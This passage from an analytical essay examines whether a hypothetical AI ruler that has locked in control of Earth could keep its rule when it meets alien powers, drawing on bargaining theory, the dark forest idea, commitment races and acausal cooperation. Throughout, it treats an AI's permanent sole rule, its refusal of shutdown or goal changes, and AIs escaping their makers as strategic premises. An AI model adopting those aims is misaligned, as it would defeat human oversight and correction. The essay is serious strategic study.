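The danger grows with the number of powers that could cause it. If 40 are within range and each has a 1% chance of ever triggering the decay in time to reach the AI, the chance that none of them does is only about 67%. Jordan Stone, who led the physicists' survey, makes a similar argument in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Stone also counts self-replicating machines and exotic forms of matter among the possible causes of disaster, and thinks that one of hundreds of thousands of independent groups would almost certainly cause a disaster. A commenter on the essay replies that a civilization with even one Dyson swarm would be practically invulnerable unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. The risk from vacuum decay fits that exception fairly well, because it depends on physics beyond what anyone has tested.

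### The dark forest hypothesis

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations are like armed hunters in a forest at night, and anyone who makes a noise gets shot. The *dark forest hypothesis* is that the real universe works this way, which would explain why we see no other civilizations.

The argument assumes that every civilization wants above all to survive, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed. No civilization can be sure that another is peaceful. It also cannot count on a weak neighbour staying weak, because technology sometimes advances very quickly. The safest policy is therefore to destroy any civilization as soon as it reveals itself.

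Fear alone doesn't make that policy safe. Hunters must also be able to hide, strike without giving themselves away, and leave no survivors.

An expanding power would find it hard to hide, because waste heat from the AI's solar collectors would be visible from far away. The AI could spread more quietly with small probes, as Ivliev suggests, but it would have much less energy for fighting. So a civilization that hides well gives up much of the growth that was supposed to make civilizations dangerous.

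Striking without being identified looks more feasible. A projectile's path points back to where it came from, but a careful attacker could launch from a remote base it was willing to lose. A long war against a whole galaxy would be much harder to conceal, and others might intervene.

The requirement to leave no survivors is the hardest to meet. Like the silent ruler, a hunter that waited for the work on Mercury would have only 31 years to stop the AI's probes. Even a strike at nearly the speed of light would arrive in time only if the hunter were within about 15 light years. A later strike could destroy Earth, but the AI would still have copies elsewhere and proof that it had an enemy.

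Earth's survival is evidence against a nearby hunter that destroys every planet with life. A civilization with large telescopes could have detected life here hundreds of millions of years ago, so such a hunter would probably have destroyed Earth already. Only survivors can make this observation, which weakens the evidence. Earth's survival is much weaker evidence about hunters that attack only after detecting technology. Humans have been sending out radio signals for only about a century, so even a hunter that struck at nearly the speed of light would have to be within about 50 light years to have hit us by now.

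The dark forest is therefore a serious danger mainly in the AI's first decades, and only if a hunter is very close. The hypothesis is less convincing as an explanation for why the whole universe is silent, because a single civilization that spread far enough to survive being seen would no longer need to hide and could fill much of the space around it.

### Machines that hunt life

The *Berserker hypothesis* replaces the hidden hunters with self-replicating machines that destroy life wherever they find it. Its name comes from stories Fred Saberhagen began publishing in the 1960s. The machines might be weapons left over from an old war, or an AI that turned on its makers.

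If such machines had already spread through the galaxy, they would avoid the attacker's biggest problem, because they would have local materials and short supply lines and could reach a new target within years. They also would not need to know in advance which civilizations will become dangerous, since they could leave a post in every star system.

For this to work, the machines must keep their purpose through an enormous number of copies. That may be possible, since the methods that could preserve an AI's goals on Earth might also preserve theirs. It is harder to explain why Earth has had life for more than 3 billion years. Machines that attacked all life and had filled the galaxy would have had plenty of time to find it. They could instead be waiting for some later sign, such as construction in space, which would make them a hostile version of the silent ruler.

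A few arriving machines would have much worse prospects against an AI that already ruled a galaxy. They would need time and raw materials to multiply, and the AI could watch for unexplained heat or missing asteroids. Wiblin describes such machines as the attacker's best hope in a long war, because they would let it fight from inside the defender's galaxy instead of across millions of light years. They would probably succeed only if earlier attacks had damaged the defender's sensors.

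### Torres's case against settling space

In 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that space settlement could lead to war even without aliens. Settlers in different places would develop into different species, with their own bodies, cultures and politics. They would have terrible weapons and be too far apart to understand each other or check each other's intentions, so each would have a reason to attack first. Torres concluded that "every second of delayed colonization" would be desirable (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

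The argument borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people live in fear of each other unless a power above them, which he called the Leviathan, keeps order. In a popular version of the argument, Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres asks whether a cosmic Leviathan could keep the peace between species. Distance makes this difficult, because a government can't stop a war that it learns about thousands of years too late.

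Milan Ćirković answers in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that natural selection produces aggression, and that beings who no longer evolve that way would probably be more peaceful. This misses much of Torres's point, because fear can give even a peaceful civilization a reason to attack. Ćirković is more persuasive about scale. Delays of thousands or millions of years might prevent governments from working, but delays of minutes between planets or years between nearby stars don't.

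Ćirković also rejects Torres's suggestion that someone might build a galaxy-destroying weapon. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least the energy equivalent of the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and tens or hundreds of millions of years. But an attacker doesn't need to scatter the stars to defeat whoever lives among them. The better objection is that a surprise attack makes sense only if it prevents retaliation, and a civilization with copies spread through a galaxy could nearly always retaliate.

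The argument may not apply within the AI's own territory. *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (Torres, posting as philosophytorres, 2017) argued that only a superintelligent singleton could prevent a similar war of all against all on Earth. The AI in the running example is such a singleton, and it remains one as it spreads through space if its copies keep the same goals and can rely on each other to keep them. If their goals diverge, its empire would become the collection of frightened neighbours that Torres describes. Alien powers would never have shared the AI's goals, so the argument applies fully at its border with them.

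### How much a head start is worth

The rival in the worked example started a billion years before the AI. Whether that gives it better weapons depends on how long technology can keep improving. MacAskill uses the term *technological maturity* for the point at which a civilization has made every major discovery. If reaching that point takes 10 million years, the AI and its rival will both have reached it long before they meet, and the rival's head start will not give it better technology.

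Without such a ceiling, the delay in communication would make a head start matter more. Suppose each side does its research at home and sends the results to its frontier by radio. When the two meet, the AI has existed for 1 billion years, but the newest designs at its frontier left Earth after 500 million. The rival has existed for 2 billion years, and the newest designs at its frontier left home after 1 billion. The rival's frontier would then have the results of 500 million more years of research. If technology became twice as effective every 100 million years, the rival's weapons would be 32 times as effective as the AI's.

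Technology seems more likely to reach a ceiling than to progress steadily for half a billion years, since there are only so many useful ways to arrange matter and energy. If there is a ceiling, freezing technology to prevent drift, which looked dangerous earlier, becomes safe once the AI has reached it. But a head start would still give the rival more territory and more time to study its neighbours. A ceiling would end shifts in advantage between defender and attacker, like those seen with castles and cannon, but it could leave the attacker with a permanent advantage.

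### Three possible outcomes for the AI

If defence is stronger than attack, the AI's rule survives the meeting, and in the worked example it keeps its third of the distant space. The AI and its rival might fight over newly settled galaxies near the border, but neither could push far into the other's territory. Being small would keep the AI from gaining most of the universe, but it would not threaten what the AI already held.

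If attackers have the advantage, the AI is in serious danger, especially against a rival with eight times its territory. But distance would delay its defeat. The border is half a billion light years from Earth, so weapons travelling at nearly the speed of light would take about half a billion years to arrive, and an invasion at half the speed of light would take a billion years. The AI would therefore rule Earth for at least 1.5 billion years after its launch, by which time the ageing Sun may have made the planet uninhabitable.

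The AI might also win that war, but it would then face its next neighbour. If ten equally strong powers fought until one was left, each would have a one in ten chance of surviving. The expansion of space might separate them before the fighting ended, which would improve those odds.

The third possibility is that each side can ruin the other's territory but can't take it. The AI's rule would then depend on whether anyone chose to ruin its territory. Copies of the AI hidden far from any target could make retaliation certain, which would deter a rival that wanted to keep its own galaxies, but not one that cared more about stopping the AI than about surviving. No retaliation is possible after vacuum decay.

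Nobody can put reliable probabilities on these outcomes. For illustration, suppose that the two powers fight, and that there is a 70% chance that defence is stronger, a 20% chance that attack is stronger, and a 10% chance of mutual destruction. Suppose also that the war would have a 5% chance of ending the AI's rule if defence is stronger, 80% if attack is stronger, and 50% if there is mutual destruction. The overall chance is then about 25%. About two thirds of that comes from the case where attack is stronger, so the estimate depends mostly on how far we trust the case for defence.

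## Judging whether two powers would fight or settle

The estimate that a war would have about a 25% chance of ending the AI's rule matters only if there is a war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so two powers that could foresee the outcome of a war would do better to agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. Human states have the same incentive to settle, but they still go to war. Political scientists developed their main explanation for this by studying human governments, but it assumes so little about them that most of it also applies to alien AIs.

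### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what could stop two rational states from reaching a deal that both prefer to fighting. Showing that each side expects to gain from war isn't enough to explain why they fight, because a deal might give both of them more.

Suppose the AI and a rival dispute 100 galaxies. The AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 galaxies, leaving 80 for the winner. On average, the AI would get 60% of 80, or 48 galaxies, and the rival would get 32. Any deal that gives the AI between 48 and 68 galaxies is therefore better than war for both sides, because it leaves the rival with more than 32.

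If the AI wins with probability *w* and war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the acceptable deals give the AI a share between

*w*(1 − *d*) and *w*(1 − *d*) + *d*

The range of deals that both powers would prefer to war is as wide as the fraction of the disputed resources that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A strong defence also leaves more room, because attacking would take more resources.

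A weak power would get very little from a settlement. If the rival were 99% certain to win and the war would destroy only one galaxy, the AI could expect to keep one or two galaxies. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. It excludes far stronger systems, because an overwhelmingly superior side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

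### Disagreeing about who would win

The range of possible deals disappears if both sides are too confident. If war would destroy a fifth of the 100 galaxies, 80 would be left for the winner. An AI that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning would then demand at least 64 galaxies, and a rival that puts its own chance at 60% would demand at least 48. Those demands total 112 galaxies, so no split satisfies both sides. With this much destruction, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 125%, and here they add up to 140%.

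Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree on each side's odds of winning. If they disagree, at least one side must know something that the other doesn't. They could talk, but revealing the truth can be dangerous, and neither can simply believe the other because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

In 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan would have accepted a compromise, but explaining to Russia how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

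An AI that protected itself by hiding machines far from any star would have the same problem. The rival might underestimate its defences, and the AI couldn't correct the mistake without revealing where some of the machines were.

Goldstein gives further reasons why humans and AIs might misjudge each other, and several apply even more strongly to alien powers. Such powers would have no record of earlier wars with each other, might fight in unfamiliar ways, and might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But two powers that had reached the limits of technology would at least know what weapons were possible.

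### Negotiating at the speed of light

In the worked example, where the rival starts 1.5 billion light years away, the AI's leading probes first see it about 667 million years before the frontiers meet. If the probes immediately send a question and the rival's leading probes answer at once, the reply arrives 74 million years before the meeting. Each exchange uses eight ninths of the remaining time, so the two sides could complete only about nine exchanges before less than a year remains.

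This is less of a problem than it seems, because one message could contain a whole library. It could even contain a copy of the AI authorized to negotiate on the spot, although the rival could then experiment on that copy, as it could with a captured probe.

Once the frontiers met, the forces there could talk to each other quickly, but not to their homes. Earth would be half a billion light years away, so an answer would take a billion years. The AI's copies at the border would have to make agreements that bound the rest of its territory, and copies at different borders might make incompatible promises.

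Distance also affects whether each side could check that the other was keeping a treaty. If the rival built a fleet near its home, a billion light years from the border, light from the work would take a billion years to reach the AI. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take two billion, so the AI would still have a billion years of warning if the work was visible. Weapons close to the border, or weapons that travelled at nearly the speed of light, would give much less warning. A workable treaty would therefore concentrate on what each side kept near the border.

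### Deals that neither side could trust

Two powers may agree about the odds and still fight because of a *commitment problem*. A deal would benefit both sides, but they can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

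A large enough advantage from striking first can cause war. Suppose the AI would win 75% of the time if it attacked first but only 45% if the rival did. To refrain from attacking, the AI would need at least 60 of the 100 galaxies and the rival at least 44. That adds up to 104, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this problem alone often starts wars, but it narrows the range of possible deals. If both powers had many hidden copies, a surprise attack would probably gain little, though it could gain more in newly settled galaxies, which would have few defences.

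Changes in strength can also lead to war. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning today but will have a 90% chance later. The rival expects 32 galaxies from a war now and only 8 from a war later. If the rival waits, the AI can eventually demand up to 92 galaxies. The AI would be willing to promise the rival 35 forever, since that would leave the AI with 65 instead of the 48 it could expect from war now. But nothing would force the AI to keep that promise, so the rival may attack while its odds are better. Fearon points out that the declining side may do this even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

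The most likely cause of such a change is that one power has empty space on its far side and keeps gaining galaxies, while the other is surrounded by neighbours and does not. This growth would be slow, and Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational powers can often bargain their way through gradual changes. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, but they would become rare once both sides had run out of major discoveries. The growing power could also hand over some of its new territory to keep the balance.

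Handing over territory can change the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance by a large amount. The AI and its rival could probably avoid such a war, because they could transfer galaxies one at a time along a border hundreds of millions of light years long. But if every concession made the rival stronger, its next demand would be harder to refuse. The AI could then lose everything through a series of deals, each of which was better than fighting.

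### Goals that resist division

Fearon is sceptical that wars happen because the thing in dispute can't be divided. Even when it seems indivisible, the two sides can usually settle by adding payments, taking turns or drawing lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to decide who gets construction contracts.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems. Suppose the AI and its rival hold a lottery for all 100 galaxies, with a 60% chance for the AI. On average, the AI gets 60 galaxies and the rival gets 40, which is more than the 48 and 32 they could expect from a war. But whoever loses the lottery gets nothing and could still expect 48 or 32 galaxies from fighting, so the lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

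Powers that want more of something, such as computation or happy beings, can easily divide space between them. A power that wants something not to exist anywhere is harder to satisfy, though it might accept a partial reduction. A power that cares only about total control would prefer a 60% chance of victory to any split. Fearon compares leaders who seek such risks to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many. Nobody knows whether such risk-seekers would be equally rare among AIs.

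Even with a complete list of these problems, we could not tell whether a particular meeting would end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

If fighting started, it might stay limited to the border. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. Human enemies can build that confidence around things they have in common, such as cities, civilians and prisoners. Two alien AIs might share none of these, but they could both recognize the line where their frontiers met.

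### Inspecting each other's minds

States have to guess each other's intentions from their behaviour, but an AI could let a rival power examine its software. If the rival could see that the AI's goals made it keep promises, many commitment problems would disappear. The rival might also read the AI's estimates of its own strength, which would make it harder for the AI to bluff.

To inspect the AI, the rival would study a copy of it and test it in situations where it would gain by breaking the deal. The rival would then have to confirm that the same software controlled the AI's forces, which is especially difficult when those forces are spread across a billion light years and most of them are out of contact.

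The inspection would also expose the AI's weaknesses, because the rival would have a copy to experiment on. If the two sides were unequal, the stronger one might understand everything it saw while the weaker one understood very little. The stronger side could also fake the evidence by showing an honest mind that didn't control its weapons. Each side would therefore be most reluctant to rely on inspection when it most feared the other.

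The two powers could reduce these risks by building an inspection machine together. It would examine both minds, report only whether each would keep the agreement, and then erase the data it collected. But both sides would have to trust the machine, and a much more advanced power might hide something in its design, so inspection looks most promising between powers with similar abilities.

### Merging instead of trading

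Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and employees working for the owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

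The 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans, for example by combining their *utility functions*, which are numerical descriptions of how much they value each outcome. AIs that merged into a single agent this way would not need laws to keep the peace between them.

The two powers could build the new AI in a place they both monitored and then transfer their territory to it in small steps. If either side stopped cooperating, the other would have lost only a little. The original AIs would shut down or accept the new goals once the transfer was complete.

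The obvious way to combine their goals, a weighted average of the two utility functions, could leave one side with nothing. Suppose the AI's goals get 60% of the weight and the rival's get 40%, and each galaxy produces one unit of value for whichever goal it serves. A galaxy used for the AI's goals would then count for 0.6, and one used for the rival's would count for 0.4, so the merged ruler would use all 100 galaxies for the AI's goals. The rival would refuse those terms and might insist on a guaranteed share of the galaxies instead. A weighted average works better if each side values its first galaxies more than its later ones, or if some uses of a galaxy serve both goals.

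A merger could also conflict with the measures that protected the AI's rule at home. According to the 2019 post, an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works would have difficulty merging with one that does not. An AI whose safeguards rejected every change to its goals would also have difficulty merging. Distant copies might treat news of a merger as a sign that the rival had corrupted the AI at the border. To keep the option of merging, an AI would need to settle the conditions for a legitimate merger before it sent out probes.

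### Threats and races to commit first

A power might gain more by threatening than by bargaining honestly. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then avoid a crash only by swerving. But if both throw out their steering wheels at the same time, they crash.

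Suppose the AI makes itself unable to accept fewer than 67 of the 100 disputed galaxies. The rival gets 33 by giving in and expects 32 from war, so it gives in. If the rival moves first and commits to at least 51, the AI faces a similar choice and accepts 49. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, they demand 118 galaxies between them and have to fight.

Commitments to be fair can fail in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness. The *Nash solution* maximizes the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both rules give the AI 58 of the 100 galaxies in the basic example. But if the AI has no use for more than 60 galaxies, the Nash solution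 gives it 52 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 50. If the two powers rigidly followed different rules, this difference of about two galaxies could lead to a war that destroys 20.

Kokotajlo accepts that threats and costly fights are rare in human society, but gives several reasons why AIs might be different. An AI can change its own code to make a commitment permanent, some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and a destructive enough threat could make reputation irrelevant. Reputation would also spread slowly between galaxies. If the AI refused to give in to one neighbour, one 500 million light years away would not hear of it for 500 million years.

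The main objection in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply, is that the time pressure forcing agents to commit so quickly may not be real. The running example supports this at first sight, since the AI would probably have hundreds of millions of years to think before it met anybody. But Kokotajlo's race isn't measured in years. What counts is whether an agent commits before it learns about the other side's commitments. An AI might commit early because it expected to give in once it knew more, however much time it had. (Powers that never meet could face a similar race if each tried to predict the other.)

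Still, the AI could use that time to find more flexible commitments. It could accept offers slightly below what it considers fair, or make its threats depend on what the other side has already promised. Another proposal is a required delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's plans and revise its own.

In a 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton looked for ways to reduce failures of cooperation between advanced AI systems. Research that continued into 2026 has focused on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the bargaining process that make both sides better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two powers could bargain as usual but agree to simulate the war if talks failed. If the AI had a 60% chance of winning the simulation and no galaxies were destroyed, it would get 60 on average instead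 of 48, and the rival would get 40 instead of 32. The two powers wouldn't have to agree on what was fair, but they would have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

A power could also give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra goal that the successor cares about slightly more than its original one. The best way to threaten the successor would then be to threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out that threat would do less damage to the original goal. This helps only if the threatener believes the surrogate goal is real and the successor doesn't give in more easily because of it.

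### Cook's models of war and trade

Cook's simulations of grabby civilizations include a simple model of war. With some probability, all the civilizations that could reach each other fight for the whole region. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to its territory. The winner gets all the space it could have settled if nobody else had existed, and the others lose everything.

In the less crowded of Cook's two example worlds, Earth's civilization would peacefully hold 31% of the affectable universe, about half of what it could have reached alone. If the rest of that space is occupied, a war would give it a 31% chance of holding about 63%, for an average of roughly 20%. War yields less than peace on average, even though Cook's model includes no destruction, because the winner can't reach all the space that the losers held. In the crowded world, Earth's civilization would have about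 a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving such a war.

In Cook's trade model, by contrast, civilizations can trade by each doing things the other values. A trade is worthwhile to a civilization whenever what it offers in return takes fewer resources than doing the same thing at home. More neighbours mean more opportunities to trade. Civilizations don't need to ship goods between galaxies, because each can do its part by changing how it uses its own territory.

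These models do not predict whether civilizations would fight or trade, because Cook assumes the chance of war and the value of trade. In Fearon's model, the value of trade affects whether the two sides can avoid war. If peace brings the AI and its rival trade worth 5 galaxies each, the range of shares for the AI that both would accept widens from 48–68 galaxies to 43–73. Trade worth more than 6 galaxies to each side would make a deal possible even in the negotiations that failed because both sides were overconfident.

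### How a settlement could end sole rule

The AI's rule could survive a meeting in several forms, or end without a war:

| Outcome | What the AI keeps | Main threat to its rule afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed border | Sole rule over its own territory | A change in strength or a new neighbour |
| Tribute | Its territory, minus what it pays | Growing demands |
| Merger | Some influence over a joint ruler | Its sole rule has already ended |
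| The rival conquers the AI | Perhaps some hidden copies | Its rule has already ended |
| The AI conquers the rival | Its own territory and the rival's | The next neighbour |

A border fixed by treaty would do more to make the AI's rule permanent than any other outcome short of winning a war. The border would have to last only until the era of isolation begins, when neither side could reach the other. The period just before then might be dangerous, because one side could attack so late that the other's retaliation would never arrive. The AI would therefore need defences that worked without the treaty.

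An AI that gives tribute to a rival stays in charge of its territory, but the rival can give it orders. The AI might give up galaxies or use some of them for the rival's goals. The tribute could continue for billions of years without ending the AI's rule, or it could weaken the AI until the rival took everything. If the AI survived until the era of isolation, the rival could no longer enforce its demands.

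A merger ends the AI's sole rule without a defeat. The joint ruler could be even more secure than the AI had been, but it would have mixed goals, and the AI could no longer decide alone how to use its original territory. The terms might also cover how the new ruler treats humans. The merger ends lock-in if lock-in means the AI's exclusive control, but may protect it if lock-in means that the AI's values survive as a major influence.

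Whether a merger counts as ending the AI's rule can affect the forecast more than the danger of war does. Suppose a meeting has a 20% chance of leading to war, a 30% chance of leading to a merger, and a 50% chance of leading to a lasting border or manageable tribute. If a war has a 25% chance of ending the AI's rule, war contributes 5 percentage points to *q*, the chance that a meeting ends that rule. Counting mergers raises *q* to 35%.

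## Judging whether powers that never meet could coordinate

If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, even if the AI is alone in the part it can reach. The AI could never meet or exchange messages with most of them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that powers that cannot communicate might still cooperate through *acausal coordination*, in which each acts on an implicit deal because it reasons about how the other reasons.

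If they are right, distant powers could change how the AI rules without sending anything into its territory. Whether they are right depends on what makes a decision rational, a question that has long been disputed.

### Three theories of rational choice

Suppose the AI has good reason to believe that a power in an unreachable galaxy thinks much as it does. Each can spend 1 unit of resources on something that is worth 3 units to the other, and neither will ever find out what the other did. This is a form of the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. The AI's gains and losses are:

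| | The other power helps | The other power refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI helps | +2 | −1 |
| The AI refuses | +3 | 0 |

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Nothing the AI does can affect the other power, and refusing saves the AI 1 unit in either column. A causal reasoner therefore refuses, even if the other power is an exact copy of it.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent also treats its own choice as evidence. If the two powers reason alike, the AI's decision to help is a sign that the other has decided to help too. Let *P*(H|H) be the probability that the other power helps if the AI helps, and *P*(H|R) the probability that it helps if the AI refuses. Caspar Oesterheld shows in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that an evidential reasoner should help when

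benefit > cost / (*P*(H|H) − *P*(H|R))

If the AI loses 1 unit by helping and gains 3 when the other power helps, it should help only if doing so raises the probability that the other helps by more than one third (about 33 percentage points). If the two make the same choice 80% of the time, helping raises that probability from 20% to 80%, so the AI helps. If they match only 60% of the time, helping raises it from 40% to 60%, so the AI refuses.

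Under *functional decision theory*, an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that others may also be running, and asks which output would have the best results. A functional reasoner helps an exact copy, as an evidential reasoner does. The two theories can disagree when a correlation doesn't come from a shared decision procedure. Suppose a gene makes people enjoy chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Gum protects the throat, so 89% of carriers who chew die young, compared with 99% of carriers who don't. But most chewers are carriers, so chewing is evidence that you have the gene. A simple evidential reasoner therefore avoids gum, while a functional reasoner chews it because the gene isn't a copy of their decision procedure. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that people who choose after reading the research learn little about their genes from their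 choice.

Philosophers disagree about this. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to the best-known puzzle of this kind, and about 20% gave the opposite one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that some revised versions of causal decision theory also take such correlations into account.

Even an ordinary causal reasoner would make its own future copies cooperate. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) makes a similar point, that a common ancestor would want all its descendants to help each other. The AI could therefore bind the copies on its probes to a common policy before launch, and they would still follow it after losing contact. It has no such influence over aliens, who developed independently of it.

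### Trading without contact

*Acausal trade* is an exchange in which each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate. Suppose the AI wants as many computers as possible to exist, anywhere, and a distant power wants young planets left alone. The AI could spare some planets if it predicted that the distant power would build some computers in return. The distant power would have to predict that the AI would spare those planets.

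These predictions could continue forever, since each side's choice depends on the other's. They would end if each side had a 1% chance of helping without checking, and otherwise simulated the other side and copied its choice. A simulation may contain another simulation, but the chain ends after about 100 steps on average, always with a decision to help. Every earlier step copies that decision, so both sides help. A power that always refuses would receive help only 1% of the time.

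This works if each side has the other's program. Powers that have never met would have to guess what programs exist, so detailed bargains between them are hard to believe in. Oesterheld's proposal needs less information. The AI doesn't have to simulate any particular stranger, but only to believe that its own choice is evidence about the choices of many others.

### Oesterheld's proposal

Oesterheld starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Each can either give the other 19 players $2 apiece or take $5 for themselves, and they can't talk to each other. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Players who expect the others to reason as they do should give.

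In a large enough universe, many civilizations face a similar choice. One might care only about reducing suffering and have already removed nearly all of it at home. It could do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant civilizations that value art or knowledge. Elsewhere, a civilization devoted to art may have plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that it could easily prevent. If each helps the other's cause, both get more of what they want. Researchers now call this *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

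Coordination doesn't require civilizations to repay the ones that helped them. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can either keep $2 or give the next person $5. Those who don't know their place in the line should give, because the person before them is probably reasoning the same way. Similarly, the AI could have reason to help a power that can do nothing for it, since others that the AI can't help may then be more likely to help the AI.

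Oesterheld would count the values of everyone who cooperates for these reasons, and no one else's. The AI loses nothing by leaving out a power that would refuse to cooperate anyway. Leaving out cooperators because they are weak is riskier, since stronger powers might leave out the AI for the same reason.

Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit of cooperation, all the cooperators should pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, without favouring their own. If each gave its own goals extra weight, it would miss chances to help others when the help would benefit them slightly more than it would set back its own goals. But the weights are hard to choose because preferences have no natural unit. Multiplying all the numbers in one power's utility function by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it 100 times as much influence over the sum.

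### What the AI must know about strangers

Oesterheld lists several conditions for this kind of cooperation. The partners must care about what happens in the world, including far away. Others must be able to work out what each partner wants and have some way to provide it. The exchange must also leave everyone better off.

These conditions could exclude many AI rulers. An AI that wants only a high number in its own reward counter gains nothing from events in another galaxy. One that wants computers built anywhere could benefit, but it might have nothing worth trading. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples rule separate universes and have 100 tons of steel each. Every ton the queen turns into staples is one she can't turn into paperclips, so neither gains from a deal. If practice makes each of them more efficient at one product, they end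 up worse off when each makes both products than when each makes only the one they want.

Human goals offer more room for cooperation, since a society can be happy and make art at the same time. Oesterheld suggests using biological and cultural evolution to estimate what distant civilizations value. That approach suits evolved species, but it would be much less useful if most expanding powers are AIs that escaped their makers' control.

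Small errors in guessing alien values might also ruin the attempt. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a future without the human dislike of repetition could consist of one perfect experience repeated over and over. Oesterheld replies that even a boring future would be much better than one full of suffering, so an imperfect guess can still help. The AI also doesn't need to satisfy a particular civilization. If alien values are spread fairly continuously, an action that misses one civilization's goals will satisfy another's, but if they form small, isolated clusters, it may satisfy nobody's.

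### Too many partners and too little correlation

The AI could study only a small fraction of the powers that can be imagined, and for each one that would reward an action, another would reward the opposite. The AI could partly solve this by adding up their goals, so that opposite demands cancel and what remains is what a large share of likely cooperators want. That could give it some broad guidance, such as not causing pointless destruction, but probably not a detailed code of conduct.

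Most strangers will also reason quite differently from the AI. Oesterheld answers that the sheer number of agents makes up for this. Suppose 99.99% of agents have no correlation with the AI, but a billion others are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if the AI does. By cooperating, the AI can then expect 10 million more agents to cooperate.

This reply is weaker if powers that think like the AI also tend to share its goals. Suppose 1,000 other powers share the AI's goals and 1,000 have different goals, and each can either produce 1 unit of value for its own side or cooperate by producing 3 for the other. If the AI's choice to cooperate makes each power 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the AI's side loses 300 units from the powers that share its goals and gains 900 from the others. But if the increase is only 5 points among powers with different goals, the AI's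 side still loses 300 units and gains only 150, a net loss of 150. With a billion times as many powers, the net loss would be a billion times as large.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. DiGiovanni doubts that evidential cooperation should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. Oesterheld had argued that a decision theory is a way of pursuing goals and works with almost any goals. Both could be right, since two agents can use the same theory and still weigh its conclusions differently. DiGiovanni's objection seems to me the most serious one, because it applies no matter how many strangers there are.

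Knowing too much can also remove the reason to cooperate. Suppose a player in Hofstadter's game learns from a reliable informant that 18 of the other 19 players will keep the money. The player's own choice is no longer evidence about the others, so they keep the money too, as does anyone who hears a similar report. An *updateless* agent avoids this by following the policy it would have chosen before it heard the news. A very intelligent AI might predict distant powers so well that it could cooperate with them only if it were updateless.

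The field is small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject says the organization does not currently prioritize this research.

### Threats from powers out of reach

A power that can predict the AI might threaten it instead of trading with it. For example, the power could decide to destroy things in its own galaxy that the AI values unless the AI gives up certain plans. The AI would never receive this threat, so it would have to imagine it and then decide whether to give in.

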